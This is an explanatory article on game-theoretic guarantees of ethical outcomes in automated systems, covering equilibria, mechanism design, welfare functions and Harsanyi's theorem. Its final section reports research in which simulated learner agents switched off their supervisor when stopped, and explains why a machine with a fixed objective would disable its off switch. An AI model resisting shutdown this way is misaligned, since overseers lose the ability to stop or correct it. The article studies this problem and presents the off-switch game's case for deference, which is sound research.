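# Game-theoretic guarantees of ethical outcomes in automated decision systems, and where they fail

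## What a game-theoretic guarantee says

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each party depends on what several parties do. Engineers apply it to automated decision systems, such as programs that assign school places, divide a scarce resource or steer vehicles through traffic. Some designers of these systems claim that game theory lets them guarantee an ethical outcome, such as a fair division or an absence of collisions.

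A game-theoretic guarantee is a proved statement that, if certain assumptions hold, every outcome predicted by a stated theory of behaviour will have a stated property. The vocabulary comes from game theory and from mechanism design, the branch of game theory that deals with writing rules for other people to act under.

### A game and its solutions

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. It must also specify whether the players know one another's payoffs and whether each can see what the others have done before choosing.

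Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, reach a narrow crossing at the same moment. Each can go or yield. Both are programmed with the full list of payoffs, and neither detects the other's choice before making its own. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

A collision is worth −10 to each robot, a clear crossing is worth 2, and waiting is worth 0. This is a version of the game of chicken, a standard model in the field. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes work in which vehicles approaching an intersection each choose to yield or go, and the possible results are collision or delay.

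To predict what the robots will do, an analyst needs a solution concept as well as the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a solution concept as something that associates a set of outcomes with each game. Analysts can read it as advice to the players or as a prediction of what they will do. A guarantee about outcomes depends on the prediction being right.

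The most demanding concept is a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. A player who has one doesn't need to predict what the others will do. Neither robot has one here, because going is better if the other robot yields (2 rather than 0) and yielding is better if the other robot goes (0 rather than −10).

Maximin, also called the Wald criterion, picks the action whose worst possible result is best. The worst result of going is −10 and the worst result of yielding is 0, so a maximin robot yields. Randomising does not help, because going with any probability q above 0 exposes the robot to an expected loss of 10q. Two maximin robots never collide, but they never cross either. In some games this caution sacrifices nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says that maximin play by both sides leads to the same solution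 as Nash equilibrium in finite zero-sum games with perfect information. In these games, one side can gain only at the other's expense, and each side can see every earlier move. The crossing is not zero-sum, because a collision hurts both robots, and caution there means giving up the benefit of crossing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If A goes and B yields, A's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it yielded, and B's would fall from 0 to −10 if it went, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse, where B goes and A yields, is also an equilibrium. Both are called pure because neither player randomises, and neither results in a collision. If both robots yield, they are not in equilibrium, because either one could gain 2 by going.

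The game has one more equilibrium, a mixed one, in which both players randomise. Let p be the probability that B goes. A's expected payoff is −10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 12p, from going and 0 from yielding. These are equal when p = 1/6, and only then does A have no reason to prefer one action to the other. By symmetry, A must also go with probability 1/6. Both robots then go, and collide, with probability 1/36. Exactly one crosses with probability 10/36, and both wait with probability 25/36. A crossing with a thousand such meetings a day would have about 28 collisions daily. A larger penalty lowers the collision rate but does not bring it to zero. If each robot's payoff from a collision were −100 instead of −10, each would go with probability 1/51, and they would collide once in 2,601 meetings on average.

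Theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy represents. Some think the player randomises, and others think the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about a choice that may be definite. The collision rate is the same on either view. A large fleet in which one robot in six always goes and the rest always yield has the same rate as a fleet in which every robot goes with probability one in six.

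*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models an encounter between a cyclist and a car as a game with much the same structure. When the driver is human, the game has two pure equilibria, one in which the cyclist yields and one in which the car stops. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the cyclist rides on with probability 14/221 and the driver drives on with probability 7/261, so both move at once in about one encounter in 590. When the car is autonomous, stopping is a dominant strategy for it. The cyclist can count on the car to stop, and in the model the two never move at once.

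### The form of the guarantee

Every game-theoretic guarantee has the form "if assumptions A hold, then every outcome in S(G) has property E," where S(G) is the set of outcomes that solution concept S predicts for the game G.

In the crossing example, the assumptions are the payoff table and the information each robot has, and the property is "no collision". The guarantee holds if S is pure Nash equilibrium but fails if S is Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies allowed. It also holds if S is maximin, though neither robot then moves. Since the robots and payoffs are the same in all three cases, a claim that the crossing is "provably collision-free" is ambiguous until the claimant names the solution concept.

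A guarantee in the present sense applies to every equilibrium. It is often easier to prove that some equilibrium has the wanted property, and a hasty reader may mistake this for a guarantee. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the work behind that year's economics prize, defines "weak" implementation as requiring every equilibrium to be optimal. "Full" implementation also requires every optimum to be an equilibrium. A guarantee matches weak implementation, which, despite its name, is a stronger requirement than having some good equilibrium.

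A statement about "every" outcome is true even when there are no outcomes. Neither robot has a dominant strategy, so the claim that every dominant-strategy outcome at the crossing is collision-free is true but useless. A useful proof must therefore also show that at least one outcome satisfies the solution concept. A Nash equilibrium always exists in games with finitely many players and strategies if mixed strategies are allowed, but at the crossing, allowing them introduces an equilibrium in which the robots can collide.

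### Changing the rules

The robots cannot change how the crossing works, but the city that owns it can install a signal, impose charges, or ask the robots how urgent their deliveries are. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the theory of mechanism design, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. More loosely, a mechanism is any rule that turns participants' reports or actions into a decision, with or without payments. The operator is the body that runs the mechanism.

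At each meeting, the signal uses a fair coin to decide which robot sees "go" and which sees "yield". A robot does best by going when the other yields and by yielding when the other goes, so each does best by obeying if the other obeys. This is a correlated equilibrium, a way of drawing joint instructions at random such that no player, having seen its own instruction, expects to gain by disobeying while the others obey. The robots never collide, one of them always crosses, and each averages a payoff of 1 per meeting, compared with 0 under both the mixed equilibrium and maximin. *Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Planning at V2I-enabled Intersections based on Correlated Equilibrium* (2024) uses the same condition to plan routes for vehicles that communicate with roadside equipment, and aims for all of them to follow the suggestions.

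The signal alone creates a good equilibrium but doesn't rule out bad ones. If both robots ignore it and go with probability 1/6, neither gains by changing its strategy, and they still collide once in 36 meetings on average. To remove that equilibrium, the city can charge 3 to any robot that goes when told to yield. Such a robot now gets −1 if the way is clear and −13 if it is not, while yielding gives it 0, so yielding is dominant. The other robot's best reply is then to go. Each coin flip now leaves only one Nash equilibrium, so "no collision" holds in every equilibrium. Any charge above 2 would have the same effect.

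When a mechanism relies on what participants report, they may lie. If the city gives the crossing to whichever robot reports the more urgent delivery, and there is no penalty for a false report, every owner will have its robot report the highest urgency available. A mechanism is strategyproof when reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy. A fixed rota is trivially strategyproof because it uses no reports, but it takes no account of urgency. Strategyproof rules that use what people report are harder to find, and theorems rule out most of them for choices among three or more options.

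There are too many possible mechanisms to search one by one, but the revelation principle lets designers consider only direct mechanisms, which simply ask participants for their private information. It holds that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which telling the truth is an equilibrium and the outcome is the same. Allan Gibbard gave the earliest version in 1973, and Roger Myerson and others extended it to games in which the players are uncertain about one another's preferences.

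The proof is short, and an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates it. A seller and a buyer each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. The good's value to each of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, the seller asks two-thirds of her value plus 25 if her value is below 75, and the buyer bids two-thirds of his plus 8⅓ if his is above 25. A seller with a value of 30 asks 45, a buyer with a value of 60 bids about 48, and they trade at about 47. Both have misstated their values. A mechanism could instead ask for their true values and apply the two formulas itself. If the seller could gain by reporting 36 instead of 30, she could also have gained in the original auction by asking 49 instead of 45, and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Honesty is therefore her best reply to an honest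 buyer, and the same argument applies to him.

A designer who wants to know whether any mechanism can achieve a goal in equilibrium therefore needs to examine only truthful direct mechanisms. However, the principle carries over only one equilibrium. The auction just described has infinitely many others, with gains from trade ranging from zero to the highest attainable. A designer who proves that the truthful equilibrium has a good property has not shown that the others have it. Strategyproofness reduces this problem because a participant with a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind.

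### Where a guarantee can break

A guarantee can have a valid proof and still not protect the people it was meant to protect. The problem can be with the property proved, the model, the predicted behaviour or the operator.

"No collision" is a weak requirement. Two robots that wait forever satisfy it, and so does a rule under which B always yields. It also leaves out anyone who is not a player. Stakeholders are all the people a decision affects, including the patient waiting for the parcel and the pedestrian whom a robot forces off the kerb. Participants are only those who report or act, or have software acting for them. A proof about the participants' payoffs covers other stakeholders only if the designer wrote their interests into the property. The payoffs also don't show whether the city had the standing to impose the rule.

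The model can be wrong about who is playing, what they know or what they want. For example, each robot's owner might have signed a contract, unknown to the designer, with a penalty of 12 for late delivery. A robot that yields arrives late, so yielding is now worth −12, while going is worth −10 at worst. Going is therefore the dominant strategy and the maximin choice for each robot, and the only equilibrium is for both to go. The original game had no collisions in its pure equilibria, but now the robots collide every time they meet.

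Even with the right model, the players may not behave as the solution concept predicts. Nash equilibrium in particular requires each player to be right about what the others will do. Suppose two rival manufacturers each program their robots for the equilibrium in which their own robots go and the other's yield. When two of these robots meet, each gives the best reply to what its software predicts, but both predictions are false and the robots collide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of two players who each respond sensibly to a mistaken belief and miss equilibrium. It also reports a long-running objection that it is unclear how players who all choose at once would come to hold correct beliefs about each other. Custom or a shared history can give them those beliefs, as with driving on the same side of the road, but then the guarantee depends on that custom,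 and its author should list it among the assumptions. The encyclopedia's article on *Game Theory* goes further and treats equilibrium concepts as tools for analysis rather than predictions of what anyone will observe. On that view, the claim that people will play the equilibrium always needs separate evidence.

Finally, the operator can depart from the announced rules. If the city stops collecting the charge of 3, the equilibrium with collisions returns. If it secretly sells the "go" signal to A's owner, there is still no collision, but B's owner loses the even chance they agreed to. The operator may also have chosen the rules to suit itself. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize organisation's plain-language account of the 2007 economics award, remarks that one should expect the choice of an institution to reflect its designer's interests.

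### Designing an agent and designing the rules

Designing an ethical system can mean two quite different jobs. In one, the programmer of robot A chooses a row of the payoff table but controls neither the numbers in the table nor the column that B picks. A guarantee that holds whatever B does must therefore cover the worst case. Under maximin, for example, A will never drive into a collision, but it may never cross either. A better result for A depends on predicting B, and the guarantee is then only as good as the prediction. Stenseke (2023) argues in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that most of the problems posed by the main ethical theories, including those that involve strategic interaction, are also intractable, meaning that the computing time needed for an exact answer becomes impractical as the problem gets larger.

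The city, by contrast, can change the numbers in the table through signals and charges, but cannot pick a row or a column for anybody. It usually does not know the participants' true payoffs, so it has to rely on what they report or do. Its guarantee is therefore a claim about how other people, or their machines, will respond to incentives. A single company that owned both robots and the crossing could avoid most of this by writing a priority rule into its software, and the remaining question would be whether the software worked. The game-theoretic difficulty arises because different parties, with different aims, control the rows, the columns and the rules.

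## Stating the ethical requirement

A designer must state an ethical requirement mathematically before proving anything about it. In a guarantee of the form "if A, then every outcome in S(G) has property E", the requirement can go into the game G, where it changes the players' payoffs or removes some of their actions. It can also go into E, as a test that outcomes must pass. A designer who puts it only in the payoffs must still show that every equilibrium meets it.

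### Payoffs, constraints and priorities

The −10 that each delivery robot receives for a collision expresses an ethical requirement as a payoff. This method allows for degrees, since a scrape can carry a smaller penalty than a crash, and the usual ways of computing equilibria work without change. Its weakness is that a large enough benefit outweighs any finite penalty. When a clear crossing is worth 2, a robot does best to go if it puts the chance that the other goes below 1/6. If an urgent parcel raises the value of crossing to 20, the threshold rises to 2/3. The arithmetic produces this higher threshold even if nobody decided that urgent parcels justify that much risk. A designer can also set payoffs only for its own agents. The city can fine another company's robots, but it cannot make harm to pedestrians part of their payoffs.

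A hard constraint forbids an action or outcome whatever the benefit. An inspector can check compliance without knowing anyone's preferences. However, a hard constraint does not rank the permitted options, and two constraints can conflict. If robots must never risk a collision and must never keep a parcel waiting for more than a minute, in some situations they will have no permitted move, so someone has to write and justify a fallback rule. A ban on all risk would also stop the robots from moving, so in practice designers limit the probability of harm. At a thousand meetings a day, a limit of one collision per million meetings allows about a 31% chance of at least one collision in a year.

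With ranked priorities, the system satisfies the most important requirement as far as it can and uses the next one only to break ties. It can always choose an action, even when the requirements conflict. A robot that ranks safety above speed will never give up safety to move faster. But exact ties are rare, so speed would seldom affect its choices, and it would wait an hour to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk.

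One repair is to ignore small differences in risk, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose the robot ignores differences of up to one in a million. Its three routes have risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 in a million, and the riskier routes are faster. It prefers the second route to the first and the third to the second, because each is faster and the difference in risk is too small to count. But it also prefers the first to the third, because the difference between those two is large enough to count. Ranking also requires someone to put every requirement in order, while legal rules often leave some pairs unordered.

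### Fairness axioms

A fairness axiom is a condition on how an outcome treats people relative to one another. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Suppose A would pay 8 for a morning delivery slot and 2 for an afternoon one, while B would pay 6 and 4. Whoever gets the afternoon slot envies the other. If A takes the morning slot and pays B any amount from 1 to 3, neither envies the other. At a payment of 2, each values their own share at 6 and the other's at 4.

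Envy-freeness is attractive because it compares only each person's own valuations of different shares, so nobody has to measure A's benefit against B's. But an operator can also achieve it by cancelling both deliveries. A designer can rule out such waste by also requiring Pareto efficiency, meaning that no change could help one person without making another worse off. When the goods are indivisible and there are no payments, it may be impossible to satisfy both conditions, as it is with the two slots.

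The axiom of equal treatment of equals requires that people who are alike in every relevant respect receive the same share, or the same chance of it. Few people would object to this, but its effect depends on which respects count as relevant. If a lender counts every detail in its records, and the records are detailed enough, no two applicants are alike and the axiom requires nothing. If the lender counts only income, it must treat a single person and a parent of four with the same income identically.

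Statistical fairness criteria, such as equal approval rates across groups, are also conditions of this kind. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) objects that fairness tests on predictions leave out how predictions become decisions and how those decisions affect people's welfare.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one score for each option, where a person's utility is a number that measures how good the option is for them. The system then picks the option with the highest score. This method always produces an answer and makes the trade-offs explicit. However, it excludes everything except utilities, so a broken promise matters only if it changes someone's utility.

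Three welfare functions are common. The utilitarian sum is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The maximin welfare function is the smallest of the utilities, so maximising it protects the worst-off person. The strategy of preparing for the worst result is also called maximin. The Nash product is u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, which favours high totals but penalises leaving anyone close to zero.

Suppose three people face three options. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

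| Option | Utilities | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| Y | 6, 6, 4 | 16 | **144** | 4 |
| Z | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

Each rule picks a different option. Now multiply the third person's utilities by ten.

| Option | Utilities | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1,000 | **10** |
| Y | 6, 6, 40 | 52 | **1,440** | 6 |
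| Z | 5, 5, 50 | **60** | 1,250 | 5 |

Maximizing the sum now selects Z instead of X, maximizing the minimum selects X instead of Z, and maximizing the product still selects Y. Yet the third person may not have changed at all, since she ranks the options in the same order and would accept the same gambles among them as before. If the tenfold change is only a change of units, then the choice between X and Z depended on an arbitrary unit. If it reflects a real difference in how much is at stake for her, someone must have judged how her gains and losses compare with other people's. Maximizing the sum requires that comparison, while maximizing the minimum requires comparing people's utility levels.

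The product avoids both, because multiplying one person's utilities multiplies every option's score by the same factor. But it depends on where zero is. If the third person's utilities rise by 10 instead, to 11, 14 and 15, the products become 1,100, 504 and 375, and X wins. In bargaining theory, zero is what a person gets if there is no agreement, so this change is equivalent to giving her a much worse fallback. The rule then selects the option she likes least. A designer who uses the product has to decide whether a weak bargaining position should count against someone.

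Another common remedy is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. X becomes (1, 1, 0), Y becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.75) and Z becomes (0, 0, 1). The sum now picks X and the other two rules pick Y, whichever units the third person started with. But rescaling treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everyone, even if one person stands to lose a home and another a parking space. It also makes the result depend on options that no rule picks. Adding a fourth option, W, with original utilities of (0, 0, 20), and rescaling again makes the minimum pick Z instead of Y, although none of the three rules picks W.

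### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi tried to show that reasonable people are committed to judging outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) presents his aggregation theorem, which concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. The theorem uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which analysts derive from a person's ranking of lotteries. If someone is indifferent between Y for certain and an even chance of X or Z, then Y's utility is halfway between the utilities of X and Z.

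Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes. It has three assumptions:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. In effect, one can reproduce the ranking by giving each outcome a number and averaging the numbers by probability.
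- The overall ranking, from better to worse for everyone together, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is a Pareto condition.

It follows that a sum of individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, on suitably chosen scales, represents the overall ranking. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, the Pareto condition makes them equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages both each person's expected utility and the overall value. A function that preserves averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant, and the second half of the Pareto condition makes the weights positive.

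Some critics reject the assumptions. At the robots' crossing, always letting A go first gives payoffs of (2, 0), and always letting B go first gives (0, 2). If the city considers these equally good, the expected utility axioms require it to rate a fair coin toss between them as no better than either. Anyone who thinks the toss is better because it is fairer must reject one of the axioms for the overall ranking. Greaves reports that some people doubt whether those axioms should apply to an overall ranking, and that some who value equality for its own sake doubt the Pareto condition.

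The standard objection, which Amartya Sen raised and John Weymark developed, accepts the assumptions but disputes the conclusion. Utilitarianism sums well-being, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may be something other than well-being. Suppose two people are cautious about gambles, so that each one's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. Utilitarianism selects the first policy because it has more total well-being, 100 against 72. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights selects the second because it has more total von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, 12 against 10. Weymark (2005) writes in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that the criticism rests on the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, meaning that it supplies only a ranking, whereas utilitarianism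 needs the sizes of differences.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being", as utilitarians used the word before decision theory, did not refer to one precise scale, so there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with his own. On her account, the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead respond to Sen by adding assumptions strong enough to give the theorem's conclusion utilitarian content.

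Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem establishes at most a weighted sum. Each person's ranking of lotteries fixes their utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, and the theorem does not determine how one person's unit compares with another's. The tenfold change exposed this problem, which remains even if she is right about well-being. A designer who cites Harsanyi to justify adding up scores therefore needs a separate argument for the weights. The designer also needs scores that reflect people's choices among lotteries, which five-point satisfaction ratings do not.

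### Rewards for several stakeholders

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) presents a framework that applies several such rules to automated decisions. For each case, such as a loan application, a model predicts how likely each outcome is under each possible action. Each stakeholder has a reward function that gives every combination of case, action and outcome a score from 0 to 1. Where there are too many combinations to score individually, a second model learns the scores from a sample. The system averages each stakeholder's rewards over the predicted outcomes, and a compromise rule uses these averages to choose an action.

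The framework treats both the weighted sum and maximin as compromise rules. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rewards, which always gives the same choice as maximising the Nash product. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the stakeholders' gains over their fallbacks. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each stakeholder gets some fraction of the way from their fallback to their ideal, and the rule maximises the smallest of these fractions. Compromise programming minimises the distance from the point at which everyone would have their ideal.

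Applied to the three-person example, with fallbacks of zero, equal weights and each person's best option as their ideal, the rules choose as follows.

| Rule | Original utilities | Third person's × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X | Z |
| Maximin | Z | X |
| Nash product, Nash bargaining, proportional fairness | Y | Y |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Y | Y |
| Compromise programming | X | Z |

Vineis and colleagues say that rewards can be scaled to between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality". This is true for the Nash bargaining and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, as long as the designer also rescales the fallbacks. But for the sum, maximin and compromise programming, the scaling determines how much one stakeholder's gain counts relative to another's.

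The order of averaging and taking the minimum also matters. Suppose one action gives two people rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives (0.4, 0.4). The first action gives each person 0.5 on average, so it is the maximin choice if rewards are averaged first, even though it always leaves one person with nothing. A designer who wants to protect whoever ends up worst off has to take the minimum reward in each outcome and then average those minimums.

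Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets. For each loan application in the Lending Club data, the system could grant the loan, grant a smaller amount or refuse. The stakeholders were the bank, the applicant and a regulator. The other dataset came from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised experiment on how home visits affect infants' cognitive test scores. The system decided whether to treat each child, and the stakeholders were the healthcare provider, a policy maker and the parent.

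In the lending case, strategies that followed predictions alone tended to be accurate but did worse on equal approval rates across groups and on the variety of actions they recommended. The conflict between performance and fairness increased when the rewards were more self-interested, with the bank valuing a loan only if it expected full repayment and the applicant wanting approval whatever the chance of repaying. Better prediction models and more training data raised accuracy and profit for strategies with a single objective, but did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared with one another. In the healthcare case, maximising cognitive scores meant treating every child, so the comparison with other rules shows how each would distribute treatment.

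The framework chooses among the rules by a composite score, which is itself a weighted sum of measures, such as accuracy or fairness. The user picks the measures and their weights, and the software rescales each measure so that the worst rule in the comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1. As with the fourth option W, an irrelevant candidate can change the winner. Suppose accuracy has weight 0.6 and fairness 0.4, and rule P scores 0.80 and 0.60 on them while rule Q scores 0.70 and 0.90. P wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding a poor rule with scores of 0.30 and 0.75 makes Q beat P by 0.88 to 0.60. The rule the framework selects is therefore "optimal" only relative to the user's weights and the list of candidates.

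### Whose preferences the numbers represent

Vineis and colleagues wrote the reward functions themselves, from typical stakeholder motives plus random noise, rather than collecting them from applicants, banks or parents. The experiments therefore show how the rules behave with given rewards, but not whether the decisions would have suited the people concerned. Vineis and colleagues recommend basing rewards on authentic stakeholder input or objective measures of impact, and leave trials with real users to future work. Even with such input, people may misreport their preferences, and the basic framework assumes that they don't.

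Honest mistakes can reverse a decision. Suppose the third person's true utility for Y in the original example is 2, but the designer enters 4. Y is then chosen because it has the highest Nash product, 144, although its true product is 72, the lowest of the three options.

Vineis and colleagues derive a lower bound on a rule's composite score when some stakeholders' expected rewards are wrong by up to δ. They take the score of a smoothed version of the rule and subtract a term that grows with δ, a term that grows with δ², and a term for the error that smoothing introduces. They leave some of the constants unspecified, so the bound cannot yet be calculated for either dataset.

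Treating a group as one stakeholder can also change the result. If the third person in the original example stands for three people with the same utilities, and the designer counts each of them, the sums become 23 for X, 24 for Y and 25 for Z, so Z replaces X as the option with the highest sum. The lending model has one bank, one applicant and one regulator, so equal weights give the two institutions two-thirds of the total weight, although the regulator's reward includes access to credit for vulnerable applicants.

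Leaving someone out altogether is harder to detect. Without the third person, the options are (10, 10), (6, 6) and (5, 5), and the sum, the product and the minimum all pick X, the worst option for her. A designer might take this agreement as a sign that the choice doesn't depend on a contested ethical theory. The bound on errors doesn't help, because it covers only mistakes in the rewards of listed stakeholders. In the lending model, an applicant's guarantor, who must repay if the applicant cannot, has no reward function, so the bound doesn't account for effects on the guarantor.

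## Designing one agent: worst-case choice and deference to people

A designer who controls only one agent can use maximin to get a guarantee without predicting what other people or the weather will do. The designer can also have the agent ask a person before it acts, and give the agent a reason to accept the answer.

### Romanova's base game

In her dissertation at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, Romanova (2025) proposes a way for software to make decisions as a company director. She compares machine-learning models to sensors, which can show what is in the data but not what to do about it. To choose an action, the software needs a strategy, meaning a plan for every circumstance that could arise.

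Romanova builds legal and ethical requirements into the game, so the software discards illegitimate and unethical strategies before it looks for one to use. It also stays out of coalitions that competition law forbids. The software ranks its games by priority, and a "base game" whose aim is to preserve human life comes first.

The method discards strategies, which is a hard constraint, and ranks games, which is a priority order, so it has the weaknesses of both. It also needs a correct test of legitimacy, which game theory cannot supply, and any mistake in that test carries through to the result. Whether a merger is lawful, for example, may depend on facts that a court will establish only years later.

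Her worked example is a game against nature in which a company must decide whether to buy expensive safety equipment that it may never need. The payoff is 1 if the equipment protects one particular person completely and −1 if it protects them partly or not at all.

| Equipment | Regular natural disasters | Moderate weather danger | Good weather | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
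| Average | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Low | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The Wald criterion, or maximin, selects the high class of equipment. Romanova considers it the most obvious criterion from the viewpoint of the person at risk and suggests that some societies might require it in autonomous systems.

### The Hurwicz and Savage criteria

Romanova considers two alternatives. The Hurwicz criterion scores each action as α × (best result) + (1 − α) × (worst result), where α is a degree of optimism between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives the Wald criterion. The Savage criterion selects the action whose greatest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an action's payoff in some state of the world and the best payoff possible in that state.

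She rejects both with verbal arguments. The first is that people who depend on the system for protection would be unhappy if it relied on optimistic forecasts, unless they were exceptionally optimistic themselves. The second is that a system should try to win, by preserving life, rather than focus on a possible loss.

Her matrix cannot support these arguments, because the high class is chosen under all three criteria. Its Hurwicz score is 1, while the other two classes score 2α − 1, which is lower unless α is 1. Its greatest regret is 0, compared with 2 for the others. The high class is at least as good as the others in every kind of weather, so a designer could choose it without a special criterion.

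The criteria lead to different choices when better protection costs money. Suppose the payoffs reflect both safety and money, with α = 0.5. Bold marks each criterion's choice.

| Equipment | Disasters | Moderate danger | Good weather | Worst result | Hurwicz score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | **3** |
| Low | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | **5** | 4 |

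Romanova's reason for rejecting the Hurwicz criterion is somewhat persuasive here. With any α above 0.3, the criterion picks the low class because a large saving in good weather compensates for poor protection in a disaster. The person who bears the risk may not be the one who keeps the saving. Her reason for rejecting the Savage criterion is weaker, since the Wald criterion focuses even more on possible losses. A better objection is that regret depends on which options are available. If the company adds the option of buying nothing, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 12, the greatest regret becomes 5 for the average class and 4 for the low class. The Savage criterion then switches from the average class to the low class, even though it doesn't select the new option.

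The Wald criterion makes most sense against an opponent who gains from one's losses, but the weather is not such an opponent. Romanova describes nature as a player that uses a random strategy. If the company knows that the weather is good 98% of the time and that each of the other states has a probability of 1%, the expected payoffs are 3 for the high class, 6.93 for the average and 9.82 for the low. The Wald criterion would still pick the high class, however rare disasters were.

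### When another emergency needs the money

Romanova's original matrix could also include a state in which a different emergency arises and the company needs the money it would have spent on the best equipment.

| Equipment | Disasters | Moderate danger | Good weather | Other emergency | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Low | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

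Every row now has the same worst result, the same Hurwicz score (2α − 1) and the same greatest regret (2), so the Wald, Hurwicz and regret criteria all rate the rows equally. The company can rule out the low class, which is never better than the average class and is worse in moderate danger. The high class fails only in the other emergency and the average class fails only in disasters, so the natural way to choose between them is to ask which of those is more likely, which the Wald criterion ignores.

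More detailed payoffs could also break the tie. If the other emergency would leave ten people without protection and the company scored that outcome as −10, the average class would have a better worst-case result than the high class. The choice would then depend on how the company decided to count people, which it would have to settle before using any criterion.

Romanova acknowledges that the simple game is not optimal for a group of people, because buying expensive equipment that turns out to be unnecessary may leave too little money for vital items. She proposes scoring decisions with environmental, social and governance ratings or with measures based on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, but says that a full calculation would take a lot of data and computing power. Combining such scores would also require weights, as with any welfare function.

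Her simple game therefore guarantees only that the high class of equipment will protect the person if the weather is one of the three listed kinds and the payoffs are right. The guarantee doesn't cover unlisted states or people outside the table, and adding one plausible state was enough to remove the recommendation. An auditor of such a system should start by asking who listed the states and what they left out.

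### The off-switch game

Worst-case choice doesn't require probabilities, but it does require payoffs, and designers often cannot write down what people want. An alternative is to program an agent to serve a person's preferences while treating those preferences as unknown. In these models, called assistance games, the person and the agent share the person's payoff, and the agent has to learn about it as it acts.

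In the best-known example, a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it generally cannot achieve the objective while switched off. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) finds this behaviour in simulated learners. A "child" agent earned rewards of its own while a "mother" supervised it. When the mother intervened by stopping the child, it frequently switched her off in all five training runs of each version, but the probability that it did so rounded to zero when she corrected it instead.

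Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would prefer to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows how much utility the action would bring. Being off has a utility of 0.

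Suppose a robot is considering whether to throw away some boxes in a corridor. It puts a probability of 0.6 on their being rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 10 to the owner. With probability 0.4 the owner needs them, and clearing them is worth −10. The robot's options have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an owner who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner stops the robot whenever the action would be harmful.

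Deferring is therefore the best option by a margin of 4. More generally, let G be the expected benefit from cases where the action is good, here 6, and let L be the expected harm from cases where it is bad, here 4. Acting yields G − L, switching off yields 0 and deferring yields G, so deferring beats the better alternative by the smaller of G and L. This margin is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the robot may have, as long as the owner is rational. They compare it to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

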